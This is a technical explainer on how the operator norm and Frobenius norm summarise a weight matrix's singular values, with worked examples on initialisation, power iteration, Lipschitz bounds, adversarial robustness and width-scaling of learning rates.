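# Summarising the singular values of a trained weight matrix: the operator norm, the Frobenius norm and what each hides

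## What singular values say about a layer

The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks vectors that point in certain special directions. Training a neural network adjusts the numbers in its weight matrices. A single weight matrix can hold millions of numbers, too many to read one by one. Its singular values form a much shorter list, a thousand for a matrix with a thousand rows and a thousand columns, and they describe how the matrix changes the size of the signals that pass through it.

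Engineers care about singular values because quantities that grow too large or too small inside a network cause trouble. *Modular Manifolds*, an essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, mentions numerical overflow and underflow, and the difficulty of designing a good training algorithm when the size of the weights keeps changing. But even a thousand numbers per layer is a lot to follow over a training run, so people usually summarise them with either the operator norm or the Frobenius norm.

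### A layer as a matrix acting on a vector

A layer multiplies its input x, a vector of n numbers, by a weight matrix W with m rows and n columns. The output Wx is a vector of m numbers, each a weighted sum of all the inputs, with one row of W supplying the weights. Many layers then add a constant vector and apply a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero, but the singular values of W describe only the multiplication.

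The gain of a layer for a given input x is the length of the output Wx divided by the length of x, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Scaling x scales Wx by the same factor, so the gain depends only on the direction of x. *Matrix norm*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Boyd and Lall, starts from the observation that the gain varies with that direction. If two inputs differ by a vector d, their outputs differ by Wd, so the layer pushes similar inputs far apart when they differ along a high-gain direction.

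The gain can vary a lot between inputs, even for a small matrix. Let W have the rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (3, 4) and (0, 5), which both have length 5, so the gain is 5 for each. The input (1, 1), of length 1.41, becomes (3, 9), of length 9.49, so its gain is 6.71. The input (1, −1), also of length 1.41, becomes (3, −1), of length 3.16, so its gain is only 2.24.

### Rotate, stretch, rotate

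The inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) are special for this matrix. They are perpendicular to each other, and so are their outputs. Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions that it sends to perpendicular output directions, and the singular value decomposition is the formula that picks them out:

W = U Σ Vᵀ

The factors in W = UΣVᵀ act on an input from right to left. First, Vᵀ rotates the input (possibly with a reflection) so that the input directions v₁, v₂, …, called the right singular vectors, line up with the coordinate axes. Then Σ, which is zero except for the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0 on its diagonal, multiplies each coordinate by its own singular value. Finally, U rotates the axes onto the matching output directions u₁, u₂, …, called the left singular vectors. W therefore turns each vᵢ into σᵢuᵢ.

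A weight matrix turns the sphere of all length-1 inputs into an ellipsoid. The first rotation leaves the sphere unchanged, the stretch lengthens it along some axes and shrinks it along others, and the second rotation turns the resulting ellipsoid. Boyd and Lall point out in *Singular Value Decomposition* that this happens for every matrix, with the left singular vectors lying along the ellipsoid's axes and the singular values equal to the distances from its centre to its surface along them.

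An input that points in none of the special directions is a mixture of them, and its gain follows from the mixture. Let cᵢ be the cosine of the angle between x and vᵢ, so that c₁², c₂² and so on are the shares of the input's squared length that lie along each direction. They sum to one. Since the outputs along different uᵢ are perpendicular, Pythagoras's theorem applies and

gain² = c₁²σ₁² + c₂²σ₂² + …

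The squared gain is therefore a weighted average of the squared singular values, and the input's direction sets the weights. In the small example the singular values are 6.71 and 2.24, with squares 45 and 5. The input (1, 0) lies halfway between the two special directions, so its squared gain is (45 + 5)/2 = 25 and its gain is 5, as found above.

Singular values are easy to confuse with eigenvalues. An eigenvalue belongs to a direction that the matrix maps onto itself. The eigenvalues of the example are 3 and 5, yet some input has a gain of 6.71. The squares of the singular values of W are the eigenvalues of another matrix, WᵀW. Many papers on neural networks plot these squares, often divided by the number of rows, so readers comparing numbers between papers have to check which quantity is plotted.

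A matrix with m rows and n columns has as many singular values as the smaller of m and n. If a layer has more inputs than outputs, at least n − m perpendicular input directions have a gain of zero, so changing the input only along those directions does not change the layer's output.

The operator norm of W, also called the spectral norm, is its largest singular value, which is the greatest gain any input can receive. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of W, which equals the square root of the sum of its squared singular values. In the small example, the operator norm is about 6.71 and the Frobenius norm is √50 ≈ 7.07. The squared entries (9 + 16 + 25) and the squared singular values (45 + 5) both sum to 50.

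### The random starting point

Before training, the software usually fills each weight matrix with independent random numbers that have mean zero and a small standard deviation s. Glorot initialisation, a common method, sets s to the square root of 2/(m + n) for an m by n matrix, which is 1/√n when the matrix is square. It has a normal and a uniform version, and *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (2025) gives the uniform one as a typical choice.

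No single entry of such a matrix is predictable, but the list of singular values is, very nearly. The Marchenko–Pastur law describes it. Rudelson and Vershynin (2010), in *Non-asymptotic theory of random matrices*, state the law for a matrix with N rows and n columns, N at least as large as n, whose entries have standard deviation 1. Let both dimensions grow while the ratio y = n/N settles at a constant. The eigenvalues of WᵀW/N then spread over the interval from (1 − √y)² to (1 + √y)², with density

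√((b − x)(x − a)) / (2πxy)

where a and b are the two ends of the interval. Square roots turn these eigenvalues into singular values of W/√N, and multiplying by √N gives the singular values of W itself, which run from √N − √n to √N + √n. Entries with standard deviation s scale everything by s. So for any m by n matrix of independent random entries, the singular values lie approximately between

s|√m − √n| and s(√m + √n)

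For a square matrix with s = 1/√n, the singular values range from 0 to 2, whatever the size of the matrix. For a tall matrix, the range starts above zero. With 4000 rows, 1000 columns and s = 1/√1000, it runs from 1 to 3, so the matrix doesn't shrink any input direction close to zero.

The upper edge is the sum of two terms, s√m and s√n. An input of length 1 chosen without looking at the matrix produces m outputs, each a random number with standard deviation s, so the output vector has length about s√m. Choosing the worst input after looking at the matrix allows a search over n dimensions, which can increase that length by up to about s√n. For normally distributed entries, this argument can be made rigorous. Vershynin (2010), in *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices*, reproduces a proof that compares the matrix with a simpler random quantity, whose maximum is the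 sum of the lengths of two random vectors, one with m entries and one with n. Their average lengths are at most s√m and s√n.

The law describes matrices in the limit of infinite size, so its edges are only approximate for a real layer. For normally distributed entries with s = 1, Vershynin gives a bound: with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−t²/2), every singular value lies within t of the predicted range. For a 1000 by 1000 matrix with s = 1/√1000, setting t = 4 gives a margin of 4/√1000, or about 0.13, so the largest singular value stays below 2.13 with probability above 99.9%. This bound is loose. The Tracy–Widom law, which describes how the largest singular value fluctuates, implies that it typically varies by about 0.01 at this size.

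The distribution of the random entries hardly matters either. The same law holds for any distribution with the right mean and variance, which Rudelson and Vershynin compare to the central limit theorem. The uniform and normal versions of Glorot initialisation therefore give the same result. The largest singular value has a limit at this scale only if the distribution's fourth moment (the average of the fourth power) is also finite, which rules out distributions that produce extreme values too often. No standard initialisation uses such a distribution.

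The singular values of a square random matrix follow a quarter circle between the edges. With s = 1/√n, the density at a singular value σ is √(4 − σ²)/π, which is highest at 0 and falls to 0 at 2. Of 1000 singular values, roughly 610 lie below 1 and about 64 below 0.1. The smallest is of the order of 1/1000, whereas the formula for the lower edge gives 0.

*SETOL* (2025), a theoretical paper on why deep learning works, treats the Marchenko–Pastur shape as typical of a layer before training. In *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, Martin and Mahoney (2018) plotted the singular values of a 512 by 512 layer in a small image classifier. Before training, they formed a quarter circle, and their squares stopped sharply at about 3.2, which puts the largest singular value near 1.8, somewhat below the predicted 2. This is probably because the software drew the weights from a normal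 distribution with its tails cut off, which has a smaller spread than the formula for s assumes. If the cut falls at two standard deviations, as it commonly does, the predicted edge is 1.76. After training, a few singular values stood well outside the quarter circle.

### Four matrices with the same Frobenius norm

Four example matrices allow a fair comparison of summaries. Each is 1000 × 1000 and has a Frobenius norm of 31.6, the square root of 1000.

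| Matrix | Singular values | Frobenius norm | Operator norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1000 values of 1 | 31.6 | 1 |
| B | one value of 20, then 999 values of 0.775 | 31.6 | 20 |
| C | 20, 20 and 14.14, then 997 zeros | 31.6 | 20 |
| D | random, spread between 0 and about 2 | 31.6 | about 2 |

Matrix A is a pure rotation, perhaps with a reflection, so it preserves the length of every input. Since all its singular values are equal, any set of perpendicular input directions can serve as its right singular vectors. Thinking Machines proposes a training method that holds every singular value of a weight matrix at 1. In a test on a small image classifier, the singular values of the first weight matrix ended up close to 1, and the classifier was more accurate than one trained with AdamW, a standard training algorithm. Yi and Song (2026) object in *ManifoldFlow* that a layer with fixed singular values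 cannot learn how strongly to amplify one direction relative to another. They propose an extension that makes the singular values learnable.

B has one large singular value, 20, and 999 small ones, all equal to 0.775. Their squares sum to 20² + 999 × 0.775² ≈ 400 + 600 = 1000. B is a crude version of a common model of trained weights, in which the matrix is the sum of a structured signal and random noise. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* also uses this model. The singular values of real noise would be spread out like those of a random matrix, but B's small ones are equal to keep the arithmetic simple.

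C has nonzero gain in only three directions (400 + 400 + 200 makes 1000 again), and it maps every input perpendicular to those three to zero. Martin and Mahoney describe something similar as an extreme of excessive regularisation, in which one or a few very large values dominate and the matrix loses almost all the rest. They produced it by penalising large weights very heavily.

D is the random starting point, with normally distributed entries and s = 1/√1000. Its squared Frobenius norm is the sum of a million squared entries, each averaging 1/1000. Because the sum has so many terms, the norm varies by only about 0.02 from one draw to the next.

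The table gives the singular values of A, B and C but not their singular vectors, so each row describes a family of matrices with the same singular values. B and C have the same operator norm and the same Frobenius norm, but their singular values differ almost completely after the first, so the two norms together don't determine the full list of 1000.

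## The operator norm: the largest possible amplification

The operator norm of a weight matrix W is the largest gain that any input can receive:

‖W‖ = max |Wx| / |x|, over all inputs x other than zero

Here |x| is the length of x. Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, start from this definition and note that the maximum equals the largest singular value, σ₁. The squared gain is a weighted average of the squared singular values, so it can't exceed σ₁², and no input has a gain above σ₁. The input v₁ puts all the weight on σ₁², so its gain is exactly σ₁.

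Because the difference between two outputs is W times the difference between the inputs, the operator norm also limits how much a layer can increase the distance between two inputs. A function is K-Lipschitz if it never increases distances by more than a factor of K, and the smallest such K is its Lipschitz constant. A linear layer's Lipschitz constant is the operator norm of W (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*).

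### Computing it by power iteration

A full singular value decomposition produces σ₁ along with everything else, but its running time grows with the cube of the matrix size. Power iteration finds σ₁ alone, using only multiplications by W and its transpose:

1. Choose a random input v of length 1.
2. Compute Wv and rescale it to length 1. Call the result u.
3. Compute Wᵀu and rescale it to length 1. This is the new v.
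4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 as often as needed. The estimate of σ₁ is the length of Wv for the latest v.

The method works because each round multiplies the component of v along vᵢ by σᵢ², with one factor of σᵢ from W and the other from Wᵀ. Rescaling leaves the proportions between the components unchanged, so the component along v₁ grows relative to every other component by a factor of at least (σ₁/σ₂)² per round. In the small example with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), the starting input (1, 0) has a gain of 5. After one round, v points along (25, 20) and its gain is 6.67. After two rounds, the gain is 6.708, which is correct to three decimal places.

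For a 1000 by 1000 matrix, one round takes two million multiplications, while a full decomposition takes billions. The number of rounds needed depends on the gap between the top two singular values. Matrix B has a large gap (20 against 0.775), and one round from a typical random start gives an estimate of 19.98. Matrix D's largest singular values are just below 2 and only about 0.01 apart. From a random start, the estimate for D is about 1.58 after one round and 1.93 after ten. The direction v takes far longer to converge than the estimate, because each round shrinks the second component by only about 1% relative to the first.

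Luo and colleagues state that the error after T rounds shrinks like (σ₂/σ₁)^T, assuming one singular value is strictly the largest. Matrix C violates that assumption because its two largest singular values are both 20. Power iteration still returns 20 for C, but the final v is a mixture of the two top directions that depends on the random start.

Training software usually runs only one round of power iteration per update. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) keeps the vector u for each layer from one update to the next, so each round starts close to the correct answer. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, agree that one round is usually enough in practice. Because each estimate is the gain of an actual input, power iteration can underestimate the operator norm but never overestimate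 it. The estimate is therefore not a guaranteed upper bound on the norm.

### What the largest singular value leaves out

B and C both have an operator norm of 20, but B reaches that gain in a single direction and C reaches it for every input in a plane. The operator norm doesn't show how many directions reach the maximum, or what happens in directions below it, such as the 997 that C sends to zero.

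A layer with an operator norm of 1 might preserve the length of every input, as matrix A does, or it might map many inputs to zero, as a wide matrix with perpendicular rows of length 1 does.

The operator norm can also be much larger than the gain on a typical input. D has an operator norm of about 2, but a random input has a gain close to 1. For a random matrix with m rows and n columns, the norm exceeds the typical gain by a factor of about 1 + √(n/m). This factor is 2 for a square matrix and 11 for a layer with 1000 inputs and 10 outputs. Yang and colleagues therefore treat the operator norm as a fair guide to the gain of a random layer only when the layer has at least as many outputs as inputs. They use it to decide how large weights should be as networks widen, partly because training tends to line up a layer's real inputs with its top direction.

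### Stacked layers and the product bound

If one layer has operator norm a and the next has operator norm b, the first multiplies the length of any input by at most a and the second multiplies the length of the result by at most b, so together they have a gain of at most ab. The same argument works for any number of layers, and it still holds with many of the nonlinear functions used between them. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never moves two numbers further apart, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The product of the operator norms is therefore an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of a network that is a plain stack of layers with ReLU between them.

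The bound is exact only if the first layer's u₁ lines up with the second layer's v₁, because the first layer's most amplified output points along u₁ and the second layer fully amplifies only inputs along v₁. *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (2022) attributes the overestimate to the fact that a single direction determines each layer's Lipschitz constant.

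For two layers that each have the singular values of B, the product bound is 20 × 20 = 400. The combined operator norm equals this bound if the first layer's u₁ coincides with the second layer's v₁. If the two directions are perpendicular, an input scaled by 20 in one layer is scaled by only 0.775 in the other, and the combined operator norm is 15.5. For directions chosen at random in 1000 dimensions, it is typically about 23.

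The gap widens with depth. For ten independent copies of D, with no nonlinear functions between them, the bound is 2¹⁰ = 1024. Nait Saada and Naderi (2024), in *A simple proof of almost sure convergence for the largest singular value*, prove that the squared operator norm of a product of k such matrices tends, as the matrices grow, to

(k + 1)^(k+1) / k^k

With k = 1 this is 4, which gives the familiar norm of 2. With k = 10 it is 11¹¹/10¹⁰ ≈ 28.5, so the true operator norm of the ten-layer product is about 5.3. *Product of Ginibre matrices* (Penson and Życzkowski, 2011) had already given a formula for the distribution of the squared singular values of such a product, and the theorem complements it by giving the largest one.

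A typical input has a gain of about 1 through all ten layers, give or take 7%, because each layer multiplies its length by about 1. The bound is nearly 200 times the true norm, which is the worst-case gain and about five times the typical gain. At a hundred layers, the true norm is about 16.5, while the bound is about 10³⁰.

Nonlinear functions complicate the comparison, because ReLU sets some entries of a vector to zero, and an unlucky choice of entries can bring two unrelated directions closer together. Luo and colleagues describe a correction for this, SeqLip, which multiplies the product bound by a factor for each pair of neighbouring layers. The factor depends on how closely u₁ of one layer can match v₁ of the next, and on the ratio of the second singular value to the first in each layer. For wide layers with random top directions and one dominant singular value each, it is about 1/π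 per pair, because the worst choice keeps only the entries where the two vectors have the same sign, and the products of those entries add up to about 1/π. With ten such layers, the correction would divide the bound by π⁹, or about 30,000. Luo and colleagues caution that the singular vectors of real networks aren't independent from layer to layer.

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard, so in practice people use bounds. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, call the product of the layers' operator norms arguably the most popular bound for large networks because it is easy to compute, but warn that it can be far too high. The product bound holds for any nonlinear function with a Lipschitz constant of 1, so it ignores the more specific fact that the slope of ReLU always lies between 0 and 1. LipSDP uses that fact and gives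 much tighter bounds, but it has to solve an optimisation problem that takes too much computation for deep and wide networks. Syed and Hu work on formulas that give tighter bounds than the product and are nearly as easy to compute.

For networks of practical size, the product of the layers' operator norms can be useless as a description of behaviour. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compared this upper bound on the Lipschitz constant with a lower bound computed from real data. Near any given input, a network behaves almost like a single matrix, its Jacobian, and the largest operator norm of the Jacobian over a set of inputs gives the lower bound. For ResNet50, a standard image classifier, on 200,000 ImageNet images, the product exceeded the lower bound by about 40 orders of magnitude. The product was already around 10²⁷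 before training.

A lower bound could be far too low if the most sensitive inputs lie elsewhere. Khromov and Singh checked this on a toy classifier with two input numbers by sampling the whole input space densely. The lower bound was 136, the dense search found 144, and the product was 389. For ResNet18, a smaller image classifier, they blended the 1000 images with the largest Jacobian norms, and the norms rose by less than a factor of two. These checks cover inputs near the data, and a determined search could find larger values, but with a gap of 40 orders of magnitude, those values could still be far below the product.

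### Adversarial inputs

The operator norm is the right measure when someone is deliberately looking for the worst case. An adversarial input is an ordinary input plus a small change chosen to alter the network's output, often too small for a person to notice. Roth and colleagues point out that image classifiers tolerate random noise well but fail badly on such inputs. Matrix B behaves the same way. A random change to its input has a gain above 2 only about four times in a thousand, and a gain above 5 practically never, but an attacker who knows the matrix can choose a change in the direction v₁, which has a gain of 20.

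Roth and colleagues show that the usual way of finding adversarial inputs is a form of power iteration. The attack passes a change forward through the network, uses the gradient to pass the result back, rescales it to the permitted size and repeats. These are steps 2 and 3 above, with the Jacobian in place of W. In their experiments, the changes that attacks found lined up with the Jacobian's top singular vectors, and training a network on adversarial inputs reduced the Jacobian's large singular values.

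An attacker therefore cares about the norm of the Jacobian near real inputs, which the layer norms bound only loosely. Roth and colleagues describe an ideal classifier whose output is constant within each class and jumps sharply between classes. Its Lipschitz constant is huge because of the jumps, but small changes to a typical input have no effect on its output.

Unlike a search for attacks, an upper bound rules out attacks nobody has thought of. If the winning class's score leads a rival's by some margin, and the difference between the two scores has Lipschitz constant K, then no change to the input smaller than the margin divided by K can put the rival ahead. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that this certificate takes little compute, since it needs only a single run of the network once the bound is known.

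The certificate is useful only if the bound is reasonably tight, and one way to tighten it is to design the layers for that purpose. Ten copies of matrix A have a product bound of 1, and every input has a gain of 1, because every direction is a top direction and the layers can't be misaligned. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses orthogonal layers, which have this property, to get a meaningful certificate from the product bound. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled the approach to image classifiers with one to two billion parameters. On ImageNet, they raised the share of images classified correctly with a certificate by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz models, for input changes of length up to 1.

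Spectral normalisation was an early and gentler way to control the operator norm. It became known through generative adversarial networks, in which a discriminator network learns to tell real images from those another network produces. At each update, the method estimates σ₁ with one round of power iteration and divides the weight matrix by the estimate. This brings the operator norm to about 1, but it shrinks every other singular value by the same factor. It would reduce B's 999 values of 0.775 to 0.039, so a single large value would weaken the layer's response to almost everything else.

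### Transformers with an enforced bound

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, tested how small a guaranteed Lipschitz bound a language model can have and still work. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are hard to bound because their attention layers, which combine information from different words, have no global Lipschitz constant. The sensitivity of these layers grows with the size of their input. Newhouse and colleagues rescaled attention, replaced the usual residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) with weighted averages, and removed the normalisation layers that usually keep signals in range. They then held the operator norm of each weight matrix below a cap throughout training, measuring it relative to √(m/n) for a matrix with m rows and n columns.

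They compared several ways of enforcing the cap. One, the spectral hammer, finds the top singular value and resets it to the cap. A single application would fix B, but C would still have a second singular value of 20. Another, the spectral soft cap, acts on all the singular values at once without decomposing W. It subtracts a small multiple of WWᵀW from W, which reduces each σ by a multiple of σ³ and so shrinks the large values much more than the small ones. A similar second step then restores most of what the small values lost.

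The largest models had 145 million parameters and learned to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in internet text. The table gives the share of tokens they predicted correctly.

| Cap on each matrix | Guaranteed Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, by spectral normalisation | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8, by soft cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16, by spectral normalisation | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |
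| none (standard model) | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |

Matching the standard model took a bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training text. Over a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation (an entry in one of the vectors that pass between layers) in the resulting model was 160, against 148,480 in the standard model. Newhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that their bound may be loose and that the model operates far from its worst case. The evidence is indirect, since an activation's size doesn't measure its sensitivity to a change in the input. But a bound of 10²⁶⁴ gives no practical guarantee, and it comes mostly from multiplying and adding worst cases that would all have to occur together.

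Bounds did better in small models. A two-million-parameter transformer with a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare's text. Newhouse and colleagues also attacked two small image classifiers, one with a bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7618.8. Both were about 45% accurate on unaltered images. As the attacks were allowed to change the images more, the classifier with the lower bound lost accuracy more slowly. The theory predicts this result, but the classifiers also had different training algorithms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bound.

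## The Frobenius norm: average amplification over all directions

The operator norm describes what a layer does to its most amplified input. The Frobenius norm describes an average over all input directions. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over the n dimensions, so that no direction is more likely than another. The squared gain of an input is c₁²σ₁² + c₂²σ₂² + …, where the shares c₁², c₂² and so on sum to one. By symmetry every share has the same average, which must be 1/n. Therefore

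mean squared gain = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / n = (Frobenius norm)² / n

The square root of this is the RMS gain, which equals the Frobenius norm divided by √n. *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability* (2026) gives a short proof that uses the same symmetry in matrix form. For inputs of length 1 spread evenly over all directions, the average of xxᵀ is the identity matrix divided by n.

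The matrices A, B, C and D each have 1000 inputs and a squared Frobenius norm of 1000, so each has an RMS gain of 1. A random m by n layer whose entries have standard deviation s has an RMS gain of about s√m, which is about 2 for the tall example with 4000 rows.

Computing the RMS gain takes one pass over the entries of W, without decomposition or iteration. The average it gives is exact only for inputs spread evenly over all directions, and a layer's real inputs usually lie much more along some directions than others.

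### How far a single input strays from the average

Four matrices with the same RMS gain can treat individual inputs very differently. The calculation is simplest for Gaussian inputs, whose entries are independent normal random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating such a vector doesn't change its distribution, so its components along v₁, v₂ and so on are also independent normal numbers g₁, g₂, …. The squared length of the output is

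σ₁²g₁² + σ₂²g₂² + …

The square of a standard normal number has mean 1 and variance 2, so each term has mean σᵢ² and variance 2σᵢ⁴. The terms are independent, so their variances add, and the squared output length has variance 2(σ₁⁴ + σ₂⁴ + …). Fourth powers give large singular values far more weight than squares do. The fourth powers sum to 1000 for A, about 2000 for D, about 160,000 for B and 360,000 for C.

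The table gives three facts about the gain on random inputs, and the standard deviation of the squared output length as a fraction of its mean.

| Matrix | RMS gain | Spread of squared output length | Median gain | Inputs with gain below 0.5 | Inputs with gain above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4.5% | 1 | none | none |
| B | 1 | 57% | 0.88 | none | 0.4% |
| C | 1 | 85% | 0.88 | 15% | 1% |
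| D | 1 | 6.3% | about 1 | practically none | practically none |

A's 4.5% spread comes entirely from slight variation in the lengths of the Gaussian input vectors. With inputs of a fixed length, the spread is zero for A and 4.5% for D, while B and C hardly change. More than half of inputs to B and C have a gain below the RMS value, because a minority of strongly amplified inputs raises the average. B's gain never falls below 0.775, while C's can fall to zero.

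*An analysis of the superiorization method via the principle of concentration* (2019) contains a similar calculation for inputs of length 1 and concludes that a large N by N matrix multiplies almost every input by nearly the same factor, the RMS gain, with relative deviations of order 1/√N. For N = 1000 that would be a few per cent, which fits A and D. The estimate fails for B and C because it holds only if no small group of singular values accounts for a large share of the total.

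Stacking layers changes the average too. The squared Frobenius norm of a two-layer product is a sum over pairs of singular values, one from each layer. Each pair contributes the product of the two squared values and the squared cosine of the angle between the first layer's output direction and the second layer's input direction. If those directions are unrelated, the squared cosines average 1/1000 and the RMS gains multiply, so two copies of C have a combined RMS gain of about 1. If the three output directions of the first C match the three input directions of the second in order, the combined RMS gain is 19. If every output direction of the first is perpendicular to every input direction of the second, it is zero. The product of the RMS gains is therefore an estimate for unaligned layers, and is neither an upper nor a lower bound in general.

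### Noise and rounding errors

Noise with independent entries is spread evenly over all directions, so the Frobenius norm is the right measure of its average effect. The textbook section *15.1 Motivating example*, on noise in linear systems, recommends the norm for this purpose but warns that it does not capture the variance.

The same reasoning applies to a whole network if its Jacobian replaces W. Tarawneh (2026), in *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks*, used it to predict how much rounding a network can tolerate. Storing numbers in fewer bits saves memory and time but adds a small error to each rounded number. Tarawneh modelled these errors as independent Gaussian noise on every weight matrix and on every vector that enters a multiplication, with a size proportional to the typical entry there. To first order, the noise at each place changes the network's output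 by the Jacobian for that place times the noise, and the total change is the sum of these terms. Because the noises are independent, the cross terms average to zero, so the mean squared change is the sum of the Jacobians' squared Frobenius norms, each multiplied by the noise variance at that place.

Tarawneh divided this by the mean squared length of the output and took the square root to get an amplification factor. He then measured the noise level at which test accuracy falls halfway to chance. Across the image classifiers he trained, that level was about 1.45 divided by the amplification factor, give or take 14%. For GPT-2 language models with 12 to 48 layers, the constant was between 1.01 and 1.13 instead of 1.45. In plain stacks of layers, the squared amplification grows roughly in proportion to depth, so a network four times as deep tolerates about half as much noise.

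The plain Frobenius norm counts every output direction equally, but a change in the score of a very unlikely class barely affects the prediction. Tarawneh therefore weighted output directions by their effect on the predicted probabilities. For language models that choose among 50,000 tokens, only the weighted version was meaningful. The first-order argument also failed for two small Pythia language models, whose measured amplification depended on the noise level. Real rounding errors aren't Gaussian, and in some image classifiers they did up to 1.5 times as much harm as Gaussian noise of the same size.

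A Jacobian is usually too large to write out, but its Frobenius norm can still be estimated with Hutchinson's method, which *Improved variants of the Hutch++ algorithm for trace estimation* (2021) refines. The method multiplies a matrix by random vectors and averages the results, which for the Frobenius norm are the squared output lengths of Gaussian inputs. The table above gives the spread of these squared lengths, and the spread of their average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. One random vector is enough to estimate A's squared Frobenius norm to within about 5%, while C needs nearly 300.

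### How the Frobenius norm hides learning

An average over a thousand directions is a poor detector of a change in one direction, and a step of training changes very few. Yang and colleagues start from one step of gradient descent on a single example. Let h be the layer's input for that example, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, so that gᵢ is the rate at which the loss changes with output i. Raising the weight in row i and column j changes output i in proportion to hⱼ, so it changes the loss at the rate gᵢhⱼ. With learning rate η, the update to the weights is

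ΔW = −η g hᵀ

Every row of this matrix is a multiple of h, so it has rank one. Its single nonzero singular value is η|g||h|, and the matching right singular vector points along h. The operator norm and the Frobenius norm of the update are therefore equal, because the largest singular value and the root of the summed squares are the same when only one singular value is nonzero. The update has its largest gain on the input that produced it and maps every perpendicular input to zero. Karkada (2024) derives the same update and draws the same conclusion about its direction in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, a tutorial on training wide networks.

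D has a gain of about 1 on a typical input. If the update has a singular value of 1, it adds to the output for h a vector as long as the original output, which substantially changes the layer's response to h. Yet the update's Frobenius norm is 1, about 3% of D's. Adding the update raises the matrix's Frobenius norm from 31.62 to about 31.64, which is less than the typical difference in Frobenius norm between two random draws of D.

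The operator norm of the updated matrix doesn't reveal the change either. It stays near 2 because one added direction of strength 1 is too weak to stand out from the random singular values. Measuring the update separately does reveal the change, since the update's operator norm is 1, compared with 2 for the whole matrix.

The mismatch grows with width. An n by n random matrix whose entries have standard deviation s = 1/√n has an operator norm near 2 at any width, but its Frobenius norm is √n. An update that fully changes the output for one input therefore has 1/√n of the matrix's Frobenius norm, or 0.3% at a width of 100,000. The changes to individual weights are also misleadingly small, because each weight starts with a size of about 1/√n and the update changes it by about 1/n.

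Yang and colleagues tested this on three-layer image classifiers with hidden widths from 16 to 4096, trained on 200 pictures of aeroplanes and cars. With their recommended scaling of the learning rates, the relative change in the hidden vectors over training stayed roughly constant as the width grew. The relative change in the second weight matrix also stayed roughly constant when measured in operator norm, but it shrank with width when measured in Frobenius norm. They call the Frobenius norm "deceptive" here because a common claim, that the weights of very wide networks hardly move, depends on the norm used.

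Real training averages the updates from many examples, which raises the rank of the combined update. In a 300 by 300 layer, however, the squared Frobenius norm of the update stayed below 10 times the squared operator norm even for large batches, while the maximum possible ratio is 300. The updates also stayed well aligned with the layer's inputs. The scaling argument assumes that the batch size doesn't grow with the width and that the contributions of different examples don't cancel.

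### The spectral scaling condition

These facts led Yang and colleagues to a rule for training networks of any width. They want the entries of every hidden vector to stay at a size of order 1 as layers widen, and they want each training step to change those entries by an amount of order 1. A vector with n such entries has a length of about √n. A layer with n inputs (its fan-in) and m outputs (its fan-out) must turn a vector of length √n into one of length √m, so it needs a gain of about √(m/n). The spectral scaling condition requires that

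operator norm of W and operator norm of ΔW both scale like √(fan-out / fan-in)

The operator norm is the right measure of ΔW because the update is aligned with the layer's input, and of W because training tends to produce a similar alignment. If the operator norm of either matrix grows faster than the condition allows, training becomes unstable at large width.

The condition fixes how the learning rate of each layer should depend on its shape. Under plain gradient descent the update is a multiple of the gradient, and both have low rank, so the change in the loss is roughly the operator norm of the update times that of the gradient. This change should be of order 1. Since the update should have norm √(m/n), the gradient must have norm about √(n/m). The learning rate is the ratio of the two:

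η proportional to fan-out / fan-in

Doubling the width of every hidden layer does not change the learning rate of a square hidden layer. The first layer's rate doubles, because it has twice as many outputs but the same number of inputs, and the last layer's rate halves. Standard practice gives every layer the same rate. The rule fixes only how the rates change with width, so the overall rate still needs tuning, but a rate tuned on a narrow network can then carry over to a wide one. Yang and colleagues use this approach to recover the maximal update parametrisation, or μP, which earlier work had derived with much heavier mathematics.

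Karkada derives the same scaling from the sizes of the vectors, without using matrix norms, and also covers smaller updates. One step can change a hidden vector of length √n by a vector of length n^r, with r anywhere between 0 and 1/2. At r = 1/2, the μP regime, the hidden vector changes by the same fraction at every width. At any smaller r, that fraction shrinks to zero as the network widens, and the network learns "lazily", meaning that it behaves like its linear approximation around the initial weights. In both regimes the weights of a wide network barely move in relative Frobenius norm, so a small relative change at a single width doesn't show which regime the network is in.

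Standard initialisation breaks the condition at the last layer, where the initial weights are too large for a layer with few outputs. Karkada trained a convolutional image classifier with standard initialisation and saw training diverge at sufficiently large width, but only after raising the learning rate from 0.1 to 1. The problem may therefore go unnoticed at moderate widths and learning rates.

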